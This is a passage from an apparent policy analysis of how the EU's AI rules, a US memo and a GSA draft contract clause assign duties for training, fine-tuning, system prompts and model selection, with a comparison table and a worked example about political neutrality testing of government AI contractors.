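Testing could often settle the dispute. An agency could put the same 500 political questions to the model with and without the contractor's prompt. If 4% of the answers are partisan without the prompt and 30% with it, the contractor has caused most of the problem. If both figures are 30%, the model is the cause, and the contractor is responsible only for choosing and keeping it. The Coalition's proposed link between violation and conduct is reasonable if agencies can run such tests, which would require the contractor's full prompt and the exact version of the model.

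The parties may dispute who chose the model. The Business Software Alliance says that government customers increasingly make this choice themselves or share it. An official who picks from a contractor's list is responsible for picking a model that suits the task, but the contractor decided which models to offer.

Contractors also worry about how the government will judge neutrality. The draft lets agencies use their own tests without disclosing the methods, unless they take action against a contractor. Secret tests are harder to train for, but a contractor that knows neither the questions nor the standard can't check its product in advance. The Association for Competitive Technology suggests that agencies publish a general description of the tests when they sign the contract and keep the questions private. It fears that without that description, officials could change the standard after a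 political disagreement, and it cites the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic, which the association supported in court.

All these groups have a financial interest in lighter duties, but the Coalition offers one alternative that would keep the duties in place. GSA could negotiate terms directly with the leading developers and publish a list of approved models. The government has far more bargaining power than a small contractor, and only the developers can answer questions about training. Contractors would then be responsible for their own prompts, fine-tuning and choice of model from the list.

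### Which activities each instrument counts

The table shows when each of the five activities can create duties or liability.

| | EU guidelines on models | AI Act, Article 25 | Product Liability Directive | US memo M-26-04 | GSA draft clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Yes, for the model's provider | Only as a change to an existing system | Yes, if the product is defective | Agencies can ask about it | Yes, data selection is named |
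| Hyperparameters | Only through the compute used | Only through their effect | Only through their effect | Not named | Not named |
| Fine-tuning | Above a third of the original compute | If substantial, or if the new purpose is high-risk | If it causes a defect | Agencies can ask about it | Yes, named |
| System prompt | No | If substantial, or if the new purpose is high-risk | If it causes a defect | Agencies can ask about it | Yes, named |
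| Model selection | Only if the developer excluded the EU | If substantial, or if the new purpose is high-risk | If it causes a defect | Not named, but the supplier provides the model's documents | Due care, disclosure and 30 days' notice of a replacement |

The rules cover different activities partly because they serve different purposes. The Commission wants to know who can document a model, so it looks for large amounts of training. The Product Liability Directive is meant to compensate people for harm, so how a product was changed matters less than the danger the change created. US agencies want to know about political slant before they buy, and a prompt can introduce slant as easily as training can.

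A company can therefore have duties under several of these rules for one change. Suppose an American firm fine-tunes an open model on 100 million tokens, adds a system prompt for sorting job applications, and sells the product to a German employer and a US agency. In the EU, the fine-tuning is too small to make the firm the provider of a new model, but the product's purpose probably makes it the provider of a high-risk system. The US agency can ask to see the prompt and a description of the fine-tuning. If GSA adopts its draft, the firm would also have to give 30 days' notice before replacing the model.

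None of the five instruments mentions hyperparameters, although a high learning rate can weaken a model's safety training even when the data is harmless. A buyer that wants to rule this out has to use its own contract to request the settings of each training run and safety tests on the finished model.
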